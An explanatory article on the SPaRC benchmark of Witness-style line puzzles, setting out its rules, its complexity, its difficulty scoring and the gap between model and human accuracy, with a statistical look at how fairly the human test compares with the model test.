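# Why reasoning models collapsed on hard spatial-logic puzzles that people solve

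## What are these puzzles, and what makes one hard?

The Spatial Pathfinding Reasoning Challenge (SPaRC) is a set of 1,000 puzzles in which the solver draws a line through a grid from a start point to an end point while obeying the symbols in the grid. Kaesberg, Wahle and colleagues at the University of Göttingen published it in May 2025 to compare the reasoning of language models with that of people, and presented it that November at EMNLP, a yearly conference on language processing. Their paper, *SPaRC*, reports that people solved 98 of 100 puzzles, while the best of seven models, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 15.8% of 500.

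A language model is a program that reads text and continues it one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Tokens are the usual measure of reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model uses on one problem. On a typical SPaRC puzzle, the model QwQ 32B wrote about 14,000 tokens, or roughly 10,500 words.

QwQ is a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out a long line of reasoning before it answers. It can try a route, notice that the route breaks a rule and start again. Developers usually produce such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They can also train a smaller model to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one. Some models let users turn the long reasoning on or off, which allows a direct comparison. *Mind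 the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B on the SPaRC test puzzles. The model solved 12.6% with reasoning on and 1.2% with it off.

SPaRC puzzles, like Sudoku, are constraint-satisfaction puzzles, which means a solution must satisfy all of the stated rules at once. Checking one rule is easy, but a choice that satisfies one rule can make another impossible to satisfy, and the conflict may not become apparent until many steps later. Accuracy on SPaRC is the share of puzzles solved completely, so a line that satisfies nine symbols but fails the tenth gets no credit.

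### The rules

The puzzles come from *The Witness*, a 2016 video game by Jonathan Blow in which the player solves line puzzles on flat panels. Each SPaRC grid is 2 to 6 squares wide and 2 to 6 squares high. The solver must draw a line from start to end along the sides of the squares, without visiting any point twice. Any such line is a valid path, even if it breaks the symbols' rules.

The line can divide the grid into regions, which are connected areas of squares closed off by the line and the edge of the grid. Several rules depend on which symbols are in the same region. The last column below shows how many of the 500 test puzzles include each rule.

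| Rule | Text symbol | What the line must do | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | `G` | Never pass this point | 313 |
| Dots | `.` | Pass through this point | 292 |
| Stones | `o-` and a colour | Keep stones of different colours in different regions | 355 |
| Stars | `*-` and a colour | Leave each star with exactly one other symbol of its colour in its region | 210 |
| Triangles | `A-` to `D-` and a colour | Touch exactly one, two, three or four sides of this square | 233 |
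| Polyominoes | `P-`, a colour and a shape number | Enclose a region of exactly this shape | 305 |
| Subtracted shapes | `Y-`, a colour and a shape number | Enclose a region from whose required shape this one has been taken away | 25 |

These counts add up to 1,733, so an average test puzzle combines about three and a half kinds of rule.

Polyominoes are shapes made of joined squares, like the pieces in Tetris. The solver may not turn or mirror them. If a region holds several, they must fill it together without overlapping.

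Subtracted shapes, which Kaesberg and colleagues call ylops ("poly" spelled backwards), take squares away from what the polyominoes require. A worked example in the SPaRC paper pairs a T-shaped piece of four squares with a ylop of two squares that touch at a corner. Removing the stem and one end of the crossbar from the T leaves a strip of two squares, which is the area the pair accounts for. If a ylop cancels a polyomino exactly, the pair places no requirement on the region. Ylops are rare in the test set, partly because they need a polyomino to act on. People judged them the hardest rule.

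### One puzzle by hand

The models in the main test received the grid as rows of text, not as a picture. SPaRC doubles the coordinates so that the text can show both the insides of the squares and the lines between them. Each position has a column number x, counted from 0 at the left, and a row number y, counted from 0 at the top. If both numbers are odd, the position is the inside of a square, where stones, stars, triangles and shapes sit. If both are even, it is a corner, and if only one is even, it is the middle of a side. The line can occupy any corner or middle of a side except a gap, and it needs two steps to travel the length of one side. A grid of 6 by 6 squares becomes a table of 13 by 13 entries, only 36 of which are the insides of squares.

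Here is a real test puzzle of 2 by 2 squares, in the form a model sees:

```
['+', '+', '+', '+', '+']
['S', '*-Y', '+', '*-Y', '+']
['+', '+', '+', '+', '+']
['+', '*-K', '+', '*-K', '+']
['+', '+', 'E', '+', '+']
```

A plus sign marks a position the line may use. The start S is at (0,1), halfway down the left side of the top-left square, and the end E is at (2,4), in the middle of the bottom edge. The top two squares hold yellow stars and the bottom two hold black ones, marked K. Each star needs exactly one partner of its own colour in its region, so the two yellow stars must be in the same region, and so must the two black ones. Both pairs may share a region, because the rule ignores other colours.

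From the start, the line can go only up or down. Suppose it goes down to the bottom-left corner and then right to the end. The full answer is (0,1), (0,2), (0,3), (0,4), (1,4), (2,4). This line stays on the border, so it doesn't divide the grid. All four stars lie in one region and each has one partner, so the puzzle is solved.

Suppose the line turns right one corner earlier, at (0,2), runs to the centre of the grid at (2,2) and drops straight to the end. The path is still valid, but it cuts off the bottom-left square and leaves one black star alone, so the answer is wrong.

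The puzzle is small enough to list all ten valid paths. Four begin by going down and six by going up. Four of the ten are solutions. Two solutions follow the border all the way, one in each direction. The other two cross the grid from side to side through the centre and put the yellow pair in one region and the black pair in another. Of the six failures, five isolate a single star and one separates the left column from the right.

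Kaesberg and colleagues took this puzzle from a test in which the model chose one step at a time. GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's downloadable reasoning model, solved it by the first route above. Its reasoning before the first move was partly about whether one star may count as another star's partner.

When a grid contains more kinds of symbol, a single stretch of line has to satisfy several rules at once, as in the solved 3 by 3 puzzle in the SPaRC prompt. The line starts on the left edge, goes up and over the top-left square, then drops to the bottom edge, separating the left column from the rest of the grid. This first stretch passes a dot and touches three sides of the top-left square, as the triangles there require. The separated column is a vertical strip of three squares, which matches the shape of the green polyomino inside it. Lower in the column is a green star, which is paired with the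 polyomino.

If the line had come down one column further to the right, it would have missed the third side of the triangle's square and enclosed six squares instead of the three the polyomino requires. In the rest of the puzzle, the line passes a second dot and then bends around a T-shaped region, which fits a blue polyomino and contains two more green stars that pair with each other. The answer takes 23 steps. The model must list all of the line's positions in order after four hash signs, so that a program can find and check them.

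### How the puzzles came about

A program generated each puzzle by picking a random grid size, filling about half of the squares with symbols, and placing a start and an end at random. It then traced every valid path from start to end and tested each against the rules. If no path passed, the program generated a new puzzle with a smaller share of squares filled. If more than 50 passed, the rules were too loose, so it tried again with a larger share.

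Every SPaRC puzzle has between 1 and 50 solutions. Kaesberg and colleagues chose the limit of 50 after trying several settings. They set aside 500 puzzles for training and 500 for testing. They also made ten smaller sets, each with 50 test puzzles and restricted to one rule or a particular combination of rules, such as stones with stars.

The program has already found a solution to each puzzle, so no failure can be due to an impossible puzzle. Solvers also get credit for any line that works, even one the puzzle's makers would not have thought of.

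### How the search grows

A solver can try every possibility on a 2 by 2 grid, but this quickly becomes impossible as the grid grows. The table gives the number of lines that run from one corner of a square grid to the opposite corner without visiting a point twice. These counts are sequence A007764 in *Self-avoiding walks*, from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The right-hand column counts only the lines that take the shortest possible route.

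| Squares per side | Lines from corner to corner | Shortest lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 184 | 20 |
| 4 | 8,512 | 70 |
| 5 | 1,262,816 | 252 |
| 6 | 575,780,564 | 924 |

Going from a 2×2 grid to a 3×3 grid multiplies the count by about 15, and the next three steps multiply it by 46, 148 and 456. Each factor is roughly three times the one before, as happens when a count grows exponentially with the area of the grid. Each added square multiplies the count by about 1.75.

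The exact number of paths differs from puzzle to puzzle because SPaRC's starts and ends often aren't at opposite corners, and gaps remove some routes. The stars puzzle above has 10 valid paths, for example, while the corner-to-corner count is 12. The table is still a good guide to the scale of the problem. In a 6 by 6 puzzle with corner-to-corner endpoints, no gaps and the full 50 solutions, about one path in 11.5 million would be correct, compared with four in ten in the stars puzzle.

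The typical line also becomes more roundabout as the grid grows. On a 2 by 2 grid, half of the twelve possible lines are as short as possible. *All Self-Avoiding Paths Through a Lattice* draws all 184 lines on a 3 by 3 grid, where only 20 take the minimum of six sides and 80 take twelve or fourteen. On a 6 by 6 grid, fewer than two lines in a million take the shortest possible route. Dots, triangles and shapes often require detours, so a solver who heads more or less straight for the end point leaves nearly all possible lines unexamined.

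A triangle or a gap can settle part of the route immediately, and each settled part rules out a large share of the remaining lines, so people do not check lines one by one. How hard a puzzle is for a reasoner therefore depends on how much the symbols reveal early on, which the path counts do not measure.

### What complexity theory proves

Abel, Bosboom and colleagues (2018), in *Who witnesses The Witness?*, studied how the time needed to solve the puzzles of *The Witness* grows with the size of the grid. Their answer relies on NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial of the problem's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast general method for one of them would give a fast method for all, but no one has found one.

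Most of the rules in SPaRC are enough to make a puzzle NP-complete without help from any other:

- Stones are enough as soon as there are two colours. With one colour there is always a solution.
- Triangles are enough even if every triangle clue in the puzzle shows the same number, be it one, two or three.
- Dots are enough when they sit on the sides of squares. For dots on corners alone the question is open, but adding gaps makes the problem NP-complete.
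- Stars are enough if the number of colours is unlimited. With a single colour the question is open.
- Polyominoes are enough even if every piece is an upright domino. Single-square pieces are easy, until single-square ylops join them.

Gaps are the exception. A puzzle with gaps and nothing else is an ordinary maze, and computers solve mazes quickly.

The proofs translate a known NP-complete problem into a puzzle. Abel and colleagues started from the problem of deciding whether a network of junctions has a round trip that visits each junction exactly once. They turned each junction into a small block of grid, called a "chamber", and each connection into a corridor. Clues inside a chamber force the line to enter it. In the simplest version with stones, every chamber holds one stone of each colour, and the line has to go in to separate them. The finished puzzle has a solution exactly when the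 network has such a round trip, so a fast way to solve the puzzles would also solve the network problem fast.

Kaesberg and colleagues cite this work to explain why their generator needed brute force. The theorems do not support quite that much. They describe the hardest puzzles, on grids that may grow without limit, whereas SPaRC's puzzles are random and stop at 6 squares a side. In the proof for dots on sides, two neighbouring chambers already take up 13 corners in a row. SPaRC's largest grid has 7. At such sizes a computer can afford to try every line, and the generator did so routinely. Nor can worst-case hardness account for a difference between people and models, since both face the same grids. (The match between the two sets of rules is close rather than exact. In the game as Abel and colleagues define it, for instance, a star cannot take a polyomino as its partner.)

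### The difficulty level

To compare results on easy and hard puzzles, Kaesberg and colleagues gave every puzzle a difficulty score. They first compute a raw score from five components:

raw score = 1.2 × rule types + 1.2 × interaction + 2.5 × grid + 1.0 × density + 1.2 × rule count

The first component is proportional to the number of different kinds of rule. Density is the number of rule symbols divided by the number of squares. The interaction component applies only if a puzzle has more than one kind of rule, and it grows with density and with the number of kinds beyond the first. The grid component grows with the area, and the last component grows with the total number of symbols. Kaesberg and colleagues chose the weights empirically. They don't give the constants of proportionality for the components, so the formula alone is not enough to score a puzzle by hand.

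The raw score then becomes a score from 0 to 5, based on where it falls in a normal distribution (a bell curve). Across a large collection of puzzles, the raw scores had a mean of 12.06 and a standard deviation of 5.27. A puzzle with a raw score of 17.33 is therefore one standard deviation above the mean. About 84.1% of values in a normal distribution lie below that point, and multiplying 0.841 by 5 gives a score of about 4.2. Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) round the score up to get the difficulty level, so this puzzle belongs to level 5, the hardest. A puzzle with an average raw score gets 2.5, which puts it in level 3. The stars puzzle has a score of 1.22, which corresponds to a raw score of about 8.4 and puts it in level 2.

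The levels are therefore something like ranks, and a level 4 puzzle is not necessarily twice as hard as one at level 2. Each level covers about a fifth of the bell curve, and level 5 begins at a raw score of roughly 16.5. The 500 test puzzles are spread fairly evenly. Levels 2 and 3 have about 120 puzzles each, and the other three levels have between 86 and 89.

Size affects this score more than its weight of 2.5 suggests. The generator aims to fill about half the squares, so a larger grid usually has more symbols too, and the rule count rises with the area. The score ignores the number of solutions, so a puzzle with one solution can score the same as a puzzle with 50. It also leaves out deduction depth, the number of inferences a solver must chain together before the next step is forced. Some large puzzles also have a shortcut. Kaesberg and colleagues found that polyominoes sometimes fill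 the entire grid, and then the solver need only follow the outer edge.

Human solving times nonetheless follow the levels closely. People took an average of 10.7 seconds at level 1, 26.7 at level 3 and 131.5 at level 5.

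## How does accuracy fall with difficulty, for models and for people?

People solved nearly all of the level 5 puzzles, although these took them much longer. The best model of 2025, o4-mini, solved just under half of the puzzles at level 1 and one of the 89 at level 5.

### The main result

Kaesberg and colleagues gave the 500 test puzzles to seven models. Four were reasoning models: OpenAI's o4-mini and o3-mini, Alibaba's QwQ 32B, and R1 70B, a Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to imitate the written reasoning of its larger model R1. The other three were instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests but not to reason at length before answering. These were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. (The numbers with a B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.)

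Each model received the rules, a key to the symbols, one worked example and the puzzle. It had to give its whole solution in one reply, without feedback or a second try. The two OpenAI reasoning models ran at medium reasoning effort, the default setting, so their scores do not measure their performance at high effort.

The human figures come from a random sample of 100 puzzles. Three people tried each puzzle, which counted as solved if at least two succeeded.

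| Solver | All | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Puzzles in the test* | 500 | 86 | 118 | 121 | 86 | 89 |
| People (100 puzzles) | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| o4-mini | 15.8% (79) | 47.7% (41) | 19.5% (23) | 10.7% (13) | 1.2% (1) | 1.1% (1) |
| o3-mini | 8.2% (41) | 29.1% (25) | 10.2% (12) | 2.5% (3) | 1.2% (1) | 0% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% (29) | 20.9% (18) | 5.9% (7) | 2.5% (3) | 1.2% (1) | 0% |
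| R1 70B | 4.0% (20) | 17.4% (15) | 2.5% (3) | 1.7% (2) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.6% (8) | 7.0% (6) | 0.8% (1) | 0.8% (1) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.2% (6) | 3.5% (3) | 0.8% (1) | 0.8% (1) | 0% | 1.1% (1) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.4% (2) | 0% | 1.7% (2) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The numbers in brackets are puzzles solved, worked out from the percentages and the size of each level.

The four reasoning models gave 169 correct answers out of 2,000, and the three instruction-tuned models gave 16 out of 1,500. At levels 4 and 5, all seven models combined gave 5 correct answers out of 1,225. One of the five came from Gemma 3, which solved only five other puzzles in the test. Kaesberg and colleagues reran Gemma 3 on the same puzzles for their April 2026 paper, and it solved four, none above level 3. A single success at level 5 is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve such puzzles.

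The April paper tested two simple programs that don't understand the symbols. One chooses a random legal move at each step, and it solved 2.4% of the 500 puzzles. The other takes the shortest route to the end that avoids the gaps and ignores every other rule, and it solved 6.4%, or 32 puzzles. In 2025, only o4-mini and o3-mini did better than the second program, and o3-mini solved nine more puzzles than it did.

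### How certain the figures are

The human percentages at levels 4 and 5 probably rest on only about 18 puzzles each. Kaesberg and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 puzzles belonged to each level, but the group sizes can be estimated from the percentages. People missed two puzzles in all, and only levels 4 and 5 are below 100%, so they missed one at each. One miss in 18 gives 94.4%, the figure for level 4. No group size gives exactly 94.5%, the figure for level 5, with one miss, but 18 comes closest, since 19 would give 94.7%. These estimates are close to what a random sample of 100 would contain on average, which is 17.2 puzzles from level 4 and 17.8 from level 5. If both groups had 18 puzzles, the other 64 came from levels 1 to 3, and people solved all of them.

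A 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could have shifted such a figure. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Wilson's formula is a common choice for small groups and for shares close to 0 or 100%:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of puzzles, p is the share solved, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 17 of 18 puzzles solved, the formula gives 86.6% plus or minus 12.4 points.

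| Solver and level | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People, levels 1 to 3 | 64 of 64 (inferred) | 94.3–100% |
| People, level 4 | 17 of 18 (inferred) | 74.2–99.0% |
| People, level 5 | 17 of 18 (inferred) | 74.2–99.0% |
| o4-mini, level 1 | 41 of 86 | 37.4–58.1% |
| o4-mini, level 2 | 23 of 118 | 13.4–27.6% |
| o4-mini, level 3 | 13 of 121 | 6.4–17.5% |
| o4-mini, level 4 | 1 of 86 | 0.2–6.3% |
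| o4-mini, level 5 | 1 of 89 | 0.2–6.1% |

At level 5, the lower end of the human interval is 74% and the upper end of o4-mini's is 6%. The choice of puzzles cannot explain a gap that large, even if the inferred group size is off by a few.

The data don't support finer comparisons. At each of levels 4 and 5, o4-mini solved only one puzzle, so the data can't show which level was harder for it. They also don't establish that people are less accurate on hard puzzles. If two misses fell at random among the 100 puzzles, both would be among the 36 at levels 4 and 5 about one time in eight. The evidence that people find these levels harder comes from their solving times.

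The intervals account only for chance variation in which puzzles were in the test. They don't include variation between people (six took part) or between runs of the same model.

### The shape of the fall

The models were already failing on easy puzzles, and their accuracy fell from there to near zero on the hardest ones. o4-mini failed on 45 of the 86 puzzles at level 1. Its accuracy fell by 46.6 percentage points from level 1 to level 5, and 37 of those points were lost between levels 1 and 3. Levels 1 to 3 accounted for 248 of its 421 failures. A model that solved every puzzle at those levels and none above them would have scored 65% on the whole test.

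Measured as a ratio, the steepest drop comes later, between levels 3 and 4, where accuracy fell by a factor of about nine. It fell by a factor of 2.4 from level 1 to level 2 and 1.8 from level 2 to level 3. The intervals for levels 3 and 4 do not quite overlap, so the drop between them is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. One more solved puzzle at level 4 would have brought the factor below five.

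Accuracy can fall to nearly zero even if a solver makes errors at a steady rate. Suppose a puzzle takes n decisions and the solver gets each one right with the same probability p, whatever happened before. It then solves the puzzle with probability p to the power n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. To match o4-mini's scores, a level 2 puzzle would need 2.2 times as many decisions as a level 1 puzzle, a level 3 puzzle 3 times as many, and a level 4 or 5 puzzle about 6 times as many, though the last figure could be anything from about 4 to 8 because o4-mini solved so few of those puzzles. These ratios are plausible for grids that range from 4 to 36 squares. The scores by level therefore fit a steady error rate as well as they fit a sudden breakdown beyond some level of difficulty.

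Models' accuracy also depends heavily on the type of rule in a puzzle, which the difficulty level doesn't capture. Two of the smaller test sets have 50 puzzles each, one with only gaps and the other with only dots. Their levels are similar, with 34 puzzles at level 1 in the gaps set and 29 in the dots set. If o4-mini's accuracy depended on level alone, it would have solved about 36% of the gaps set and 33% of the dots set, but it solved 84% and 22%. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that gaps are easier because a forbidden step is wrong immediately, whereas a missed dot shows only when the line is finished. The result for gaps also shows that o4-mini could usually read a small grid and write out a valid path through it, so its failures on easy puzzles need further explanation.

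### Later scores on the same puzzles

All the later scores on these 500 puzzles come from the same group in Göttingen. In April 2026, Kaesberg and colleagues published results for eight open models, meaning models that anyone can download. As in 2025, each model gave its whole solution in one reply. The five best were as follows, with the number of puzzles solved in brackets:

| Model | All | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
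|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.6% (108) | 64.0% (55) | 26.3% (31) | 9.9% (12) | 8.1% (7) | 3.4% (3) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 16.2% (81) | 51.2% (44) | 20.3% (24) | 9.1% (11) | 2.3% (2) | 0% |
| Nemotron 49B | 11.4% (57) | 45.3% (39) | 7.6% (9) | 5.0% (6) | 2.3% (2) | 1.1% (1) |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.2% (26) | 19.8% (17) | 4.2% (5) | 2.5% (3) | 1.2% (1) | 0% |
| R1 Distill 32B | 3.6% (18) | 9.3% (8) | 5.9% (7) | 1.7% (2) | 1.2% (1) | 0% |

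The pattern had hardly changed in a year. OLMo 3.1, from the Allen Institute for AI, solved 81 puzzles, compared with 79 for o4-mini, and its scores at the first three levels were within four points of o4-mini's. GPT-OSS 120B solved 21.6% overall and gained most of its lead over o4-mini on the easier puzzles, but it also solved 10 of the 175 puzzles at levels 4 and 5, where o4-mini solved 2.

The newest scores date from August 2026 and are much higher. Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, tested seven open models that accept pictures as well as text. These are their results with the puzzles in text form:

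| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 38.0% | 33.8–42.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 33.9% | 29.7–38.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.6% | 13.4–20.0% |
| GLM 4.6V | 8.4% | 6.0–10.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.8% | 2.2–5.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.4% | 0.4–2.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1.2% | 0.4–2.2% |

Size does not explain the improvement. Qwen 3.5 27B is smaller than QwQ 32B, which solved 5.8% in 2025, and Gemma 4 31B is only slightly larger than Gemma 3 27B. The largest model may have scored below its ability, because the group stored its parameters at reduced precision to fit it on their hardware.

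Qwen 3.5 397B did better still when given a picture of each puzzle that had coordinates printed on it and the symbols written out as words. It solved 48.4% (interval 44.0 to 52.8%), the highest published score on the 500 puzzles and about three times o4-mini's score and half that of people. Even with these pictures, every model's accuracy fell with each level, and the strongest models dropped sharply at levels 4 and 5. Kaesberg and colleagues show this in a chart but give no figures by level, so it is unclear how far the score on the hardest puzzles has risen from 1%.

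Some of the gain since 2025 could come from memorization, because the test puzzles have been public since May 2025 and newer models may have been trained on them. In their April paper, Kaesberg and colleagues raised this possibility for GPT-OSS and OLMo, whose accuracy fell when the task format changed, but they did not test it directly.

No frontier model of 2026 has a published score on these puzzles. The August study left out closed systems such as GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 and Claude. The group's software page, *Spatial-Gym* (2026), updated in November, lists no results for them either, though it offers a ready-made test that anyone with access to such a model could run. Frontier models have done well on other grid puzzles in 2026, so the best of them would probably score above 48.4% here, but we don't know how far above.

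## How were people tested, and is the comparison fair?

Six people produced all the human results on SPaRC. They were men aged 22 to 27 with backgrounds in computer science and data science. Two were doctoral students and four were student research assistants, and they all solved the puzzles as part of their paid research jobs. In April 2026, Kaesberg and colleagues compared a new group of models with the same six people's results, without testing anyone else.

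### The human test

Kaesberg and colleagues divided the 100 puzzles into two sets of 50 and gave each set to three people, for a total of 300 individual results. Each person received the rules in nearly the same words as the models did, along with pictures of each rule on a grid and a separate practice set. People then drew their lines in an interactive program that recorded the solving time, the number of attempts and the solution. They could close the window and continue later without losing progress.

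Kaesberg and colleagues asked people to spend as little time as possible on each puzzle. Anyone who had found no solution after 5 to 10 minutes could skip the puzzle or display the answer. Few puzzles can have taken that long, judging by the solving times:

| Level | Mean time | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 s | 7.1 s |
| 2 | 18.3 s | 13.7 s |
| 3 | 26.7 s | 15.6 s |
| 4 | 60.7 s | 28.8 s |
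| 5 | 131.5 s | 85.6 s |

Both the mean and median solving times grew about twelvefold from level 1 to level 5. The mean is higher at every level because a few slow solutions pull it up, most of all at level 4, where it is more than twice the median. At these speeds, a person would take about 39 minutes to solve 50 puzzles with the same mix of levels as the full test.

### What the majority vote does to the score

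Because a puzzle needed only two successful solvers out of three, 98% is not the accuracy of a typical person. Suppose each person solves a puzzle with probability p, independently of the others. All three succeed with probability p³, and exactly two succeed with probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority is therefore right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

For the majority to solve 98% of the puzzles, each person needs to solve only about 92%. At levels 4 and 5, where the majority solved about 94%, each person needs to solve about 86%.

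The vote raises accuracy that is already above 50% and lowers accuracy that is below it. If o4-mini had answered each puzzle three times under the same rule, its score would have fallen from 15.8% to about 11%, assuming puzzles of the same level were equally hard for it. Comparing single attempts would give roughly 92% for people and 15.8% for o4-mini, a gap of 76 points instead of 82.

People's errors are unlikely to be independent, because several solvers tend to fail on the same hard puzzles. If the six solvers never failed at levels 1 to 3 and solved 86% at levels 4 and 5, their individual accuracy was about 95%. The vote could also hide one weak solver's errors if the other two were strong.

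Individual accuracy was between 65% and 99%, without any assumption about independence. Each of the 98 solved puzzles had at least two successful solvers, so at least 196 of the 300 individual results were correct. At most 296 were correct, if all three solvers succeeded on each solved puzzle and one succeeded on each of the two missed puzzles. Even 65% would be four times o4-mini's score.

### How the two tests differed

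The voting rule is one of several differences between the tests, and most of them favoured people:

| | People | Models in the main test | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Drew a line | Listed every position as text | Larger |
| Retries | Could make several attempts | One reply, no feedback | Larger |
| Working surface | Could see the line and its regions | Had only their written reasoning | Larger |
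| Form of the puzzle | Picture | Rows of text | Unclear |
| Practice | Practice set, then 50 puzzles in a row | One worked example, repeated with each puzzle | Larger |
| Time or effort | Asked to be quick | OpenAI's reasoning models at medium effort | Smaller for the first, larger for the second |
| Who took part | Young men trained in computing | o4-mini and o3-mini, but not the bigger o3 | Larger |

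The picture's effect on the comparison is unclear because people and models may each have received the puzzles in the format that suited them. People would probably struggle with rows of symbols, and o4-mini scored lower when it received a picture.

Kaesberg and colleagues counted people's attempts, so people could evidently try again after drawing a wrong line, and the program probably showed them that the line had failed. They do not describe what happened after a wrong line or report how many attempts people needed.

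Retries help most on small grids. In the 2 by 2 stars puzzle, four of the ten valid paths are solutions, so someone who drew valid paths at random would need two or three tries on average. Random guessing is much less likely to work on a 5 by 5 grid, which has about 1.26 million lines between opposite corners. At most 50 of them, or about one in 25,000, can be solutions. A person who drew a line every two seconds would draw only about 65 in the average time for a level 5 puzzle. Random guessing therefore can't explain human success on large grids, but retries still help when a person can repair a nearly correct line instead of starting again.

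Having a drawing to work on may matter more on large grids. A person who has drawn half a line can see which squares it has cut off, whereas a model has to work this out from a list of coordinates. *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose* (2025) studied people playing a variant of Minesweeper, a game in which numbers show how many neighbouring squares contain mines. Players' accuracy depended partly on whether they could record intermediate results outside their heads, which the researchers took as a sign that memory limits people's reasoning. This suggests that the six participants would have solved fewer SPaRC puzzles without a drawing.

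Kaesberg and colleagues also did not test people under the models' conditions, with a text grid and a single list of coordinates as the answer. Such a test would show how much of the 98% depends on the drawing program. They made the opposite change in their April 2026 paper by having models choose one legal move at a time. The best model solved 16.0% of the puzzles.

No one has published SPaRC scores for o3, or for o4-mini at high effort, so the 2025 result does not show how well the best system available that year could do. The people tested were computing students, who are used to formal rules and coordinates. A random sample of adults might well have scored lower or taken longer.

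A rough adjustment is to use the estimate for individual people and give o4-mini credit for a puzzle if at least one of its eight attempts was correct. The scores become 92% for people and 35% for o4-mini, which narrows the gap from 82 points to 57. At level 5, the adjusted scores are about 86% for people and 3% for o4-mini, so the gap hardly shrinks. The uneven testing therefore makes the overall gap uncertain by tens of points, but the known differences do not explain the gap on the hardest puzzles.

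### How people solve such puzzles

Kaesberg and colleagues argue in the April paper that people work through puzzles step by step and go back when they notice a mistake. To support this, they cite a 2023 study of Tangram by Zamprogno, Dietz and colleagues, *A hybrid computational approach to anticipate individuals in sequential problem solving*. In Tangram, the player arranges seven flat pieces to fill an outline. Forty students and doctoral students in Berlin tried four outlines on a computer. They had no time limit and could take back moves or give up at any time.

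Zamprogno and colleagues concluded from the screen recordings that people are strongly guided by what looks immediately possible. They tend to begin with a piece that closely resembles part of the outline. This can produce a false start, because the piece may fit there perfectly and still leave a space that the others cannot fill. The Tangram task resembles SPaRC's polyomino rule, except that players may turn the pieces. But it involves no line or interacting symbols, so it offers only indirect evidence about how people solve SPaRC puzzles.

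Sudoku is closer in its logic, and researchers know much more about how people solve it. The solver fills a 9 by 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 by 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. In *The psychological puzzle of Sudoku*, Lee, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2008) proposed that people rely on deduction and pick up simple tactics as they play. For example, if a row already has eight digits, the empty square must hold the ninth.

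Lee and colleagues used a computer program to count how many digits a solver could deduce at each stage of a puzzle. The average was 4.3 for puzzles that the publisher rated easy, 2.3 for mild, 1.8 for difficult and 1.3 for "fiendish". A solver who misses one deduction in an easy puzzle can find another, but a fiendish puzzle often offers only one, or none that yields a digit directly. The solver then has to record which digits remain possible in each square and gradually eliminate them. On this account, people handle hard puzzles by switching to a method that depends on writing things down.

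Pelánek (2014), in *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles*, tested a similar idea against records from Sudoku websites. His simulated solver repeatedly fills a square that can be solved with one of two simple rules, picking at random if there are several. When neither rule applies, it chooses the square where a few simple steps rule out the other digits. Pelánek compared the order in which it filled the squares with the order people chose, using 15 puzzles with 10 to 60 solvers each. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.95 for most puzzles, where 1 is a perfect match.

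The simulation also helped predict how long people take. Pelánek combined two measures from it, the difficulty of the steps and the number of places where a next step was available. The combined measure had a correlation with people's average times of 0.74 on one website and 0.88 on another. He also considered a program that solves Sudoku by trying digits and backtracking whenever it breaks a rule. The number of times it backtracked was a poor guide to human times, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.25.

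The size of a blind search is therefore a poor guide to how hard a Sudoku is for people, and the same may be true of SPaRC. But the parallel is imperfect because a SPaRC puzzle, unlike a proper Sudoku, can have many solutions. When several lines solve a puzzle, fewer steps are forced, and Pelánek notes that people behave quite differently on puzzles without a unique solution.

### Do people stay accurate on harder puzzles?

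SPaRC's hardest puzzles, at level 5, took people just over two minutes on average. Lee and colleagues report that skilled Sudoku solvers take about 10 minutes over an easy puzzle and more than an hour over a fiendish one. People were therefore still working comfortably within their abilities when they scored 94% at level 5.

Records from Sudoku websites don't show how often people fail, because they include only completed puzzles. Pelánek found average solving times of 8 minutes on a site used mainly by experienced players and 23 minutes on one used by the general public, where the puzzles also seemed harder. *Toward a Universal Characterization of Sudoku Puzzle Difficulty* (2025) points out that players may take breaks while the clock runs, and that they improve with practice. On the second site, the improvement was large enough that Pelánek discarded the first 600 days of data. The records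 are still a reasonable guide to which puzzles are harder. Pelánek compared several ways of averaging the times on the first site and found that they ranked the puzzles very similarly.

Evidence on failure is scarcer. Lynch observes in a doctoral thesis, *Effective player guidance in logic puzzles*, that researchers have worked extensively on generating and solving such puzzles by computer but have seldom studied the players. For *Human Problem Solving*, Jarušek and Pelánek (2010) collected 780 hours of play on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze to marked positions. People solved about 2,000 problems in that time, an average of 23 minutes of play per solved problem. Some problems were far harder than others, and earlier research did not explain why.

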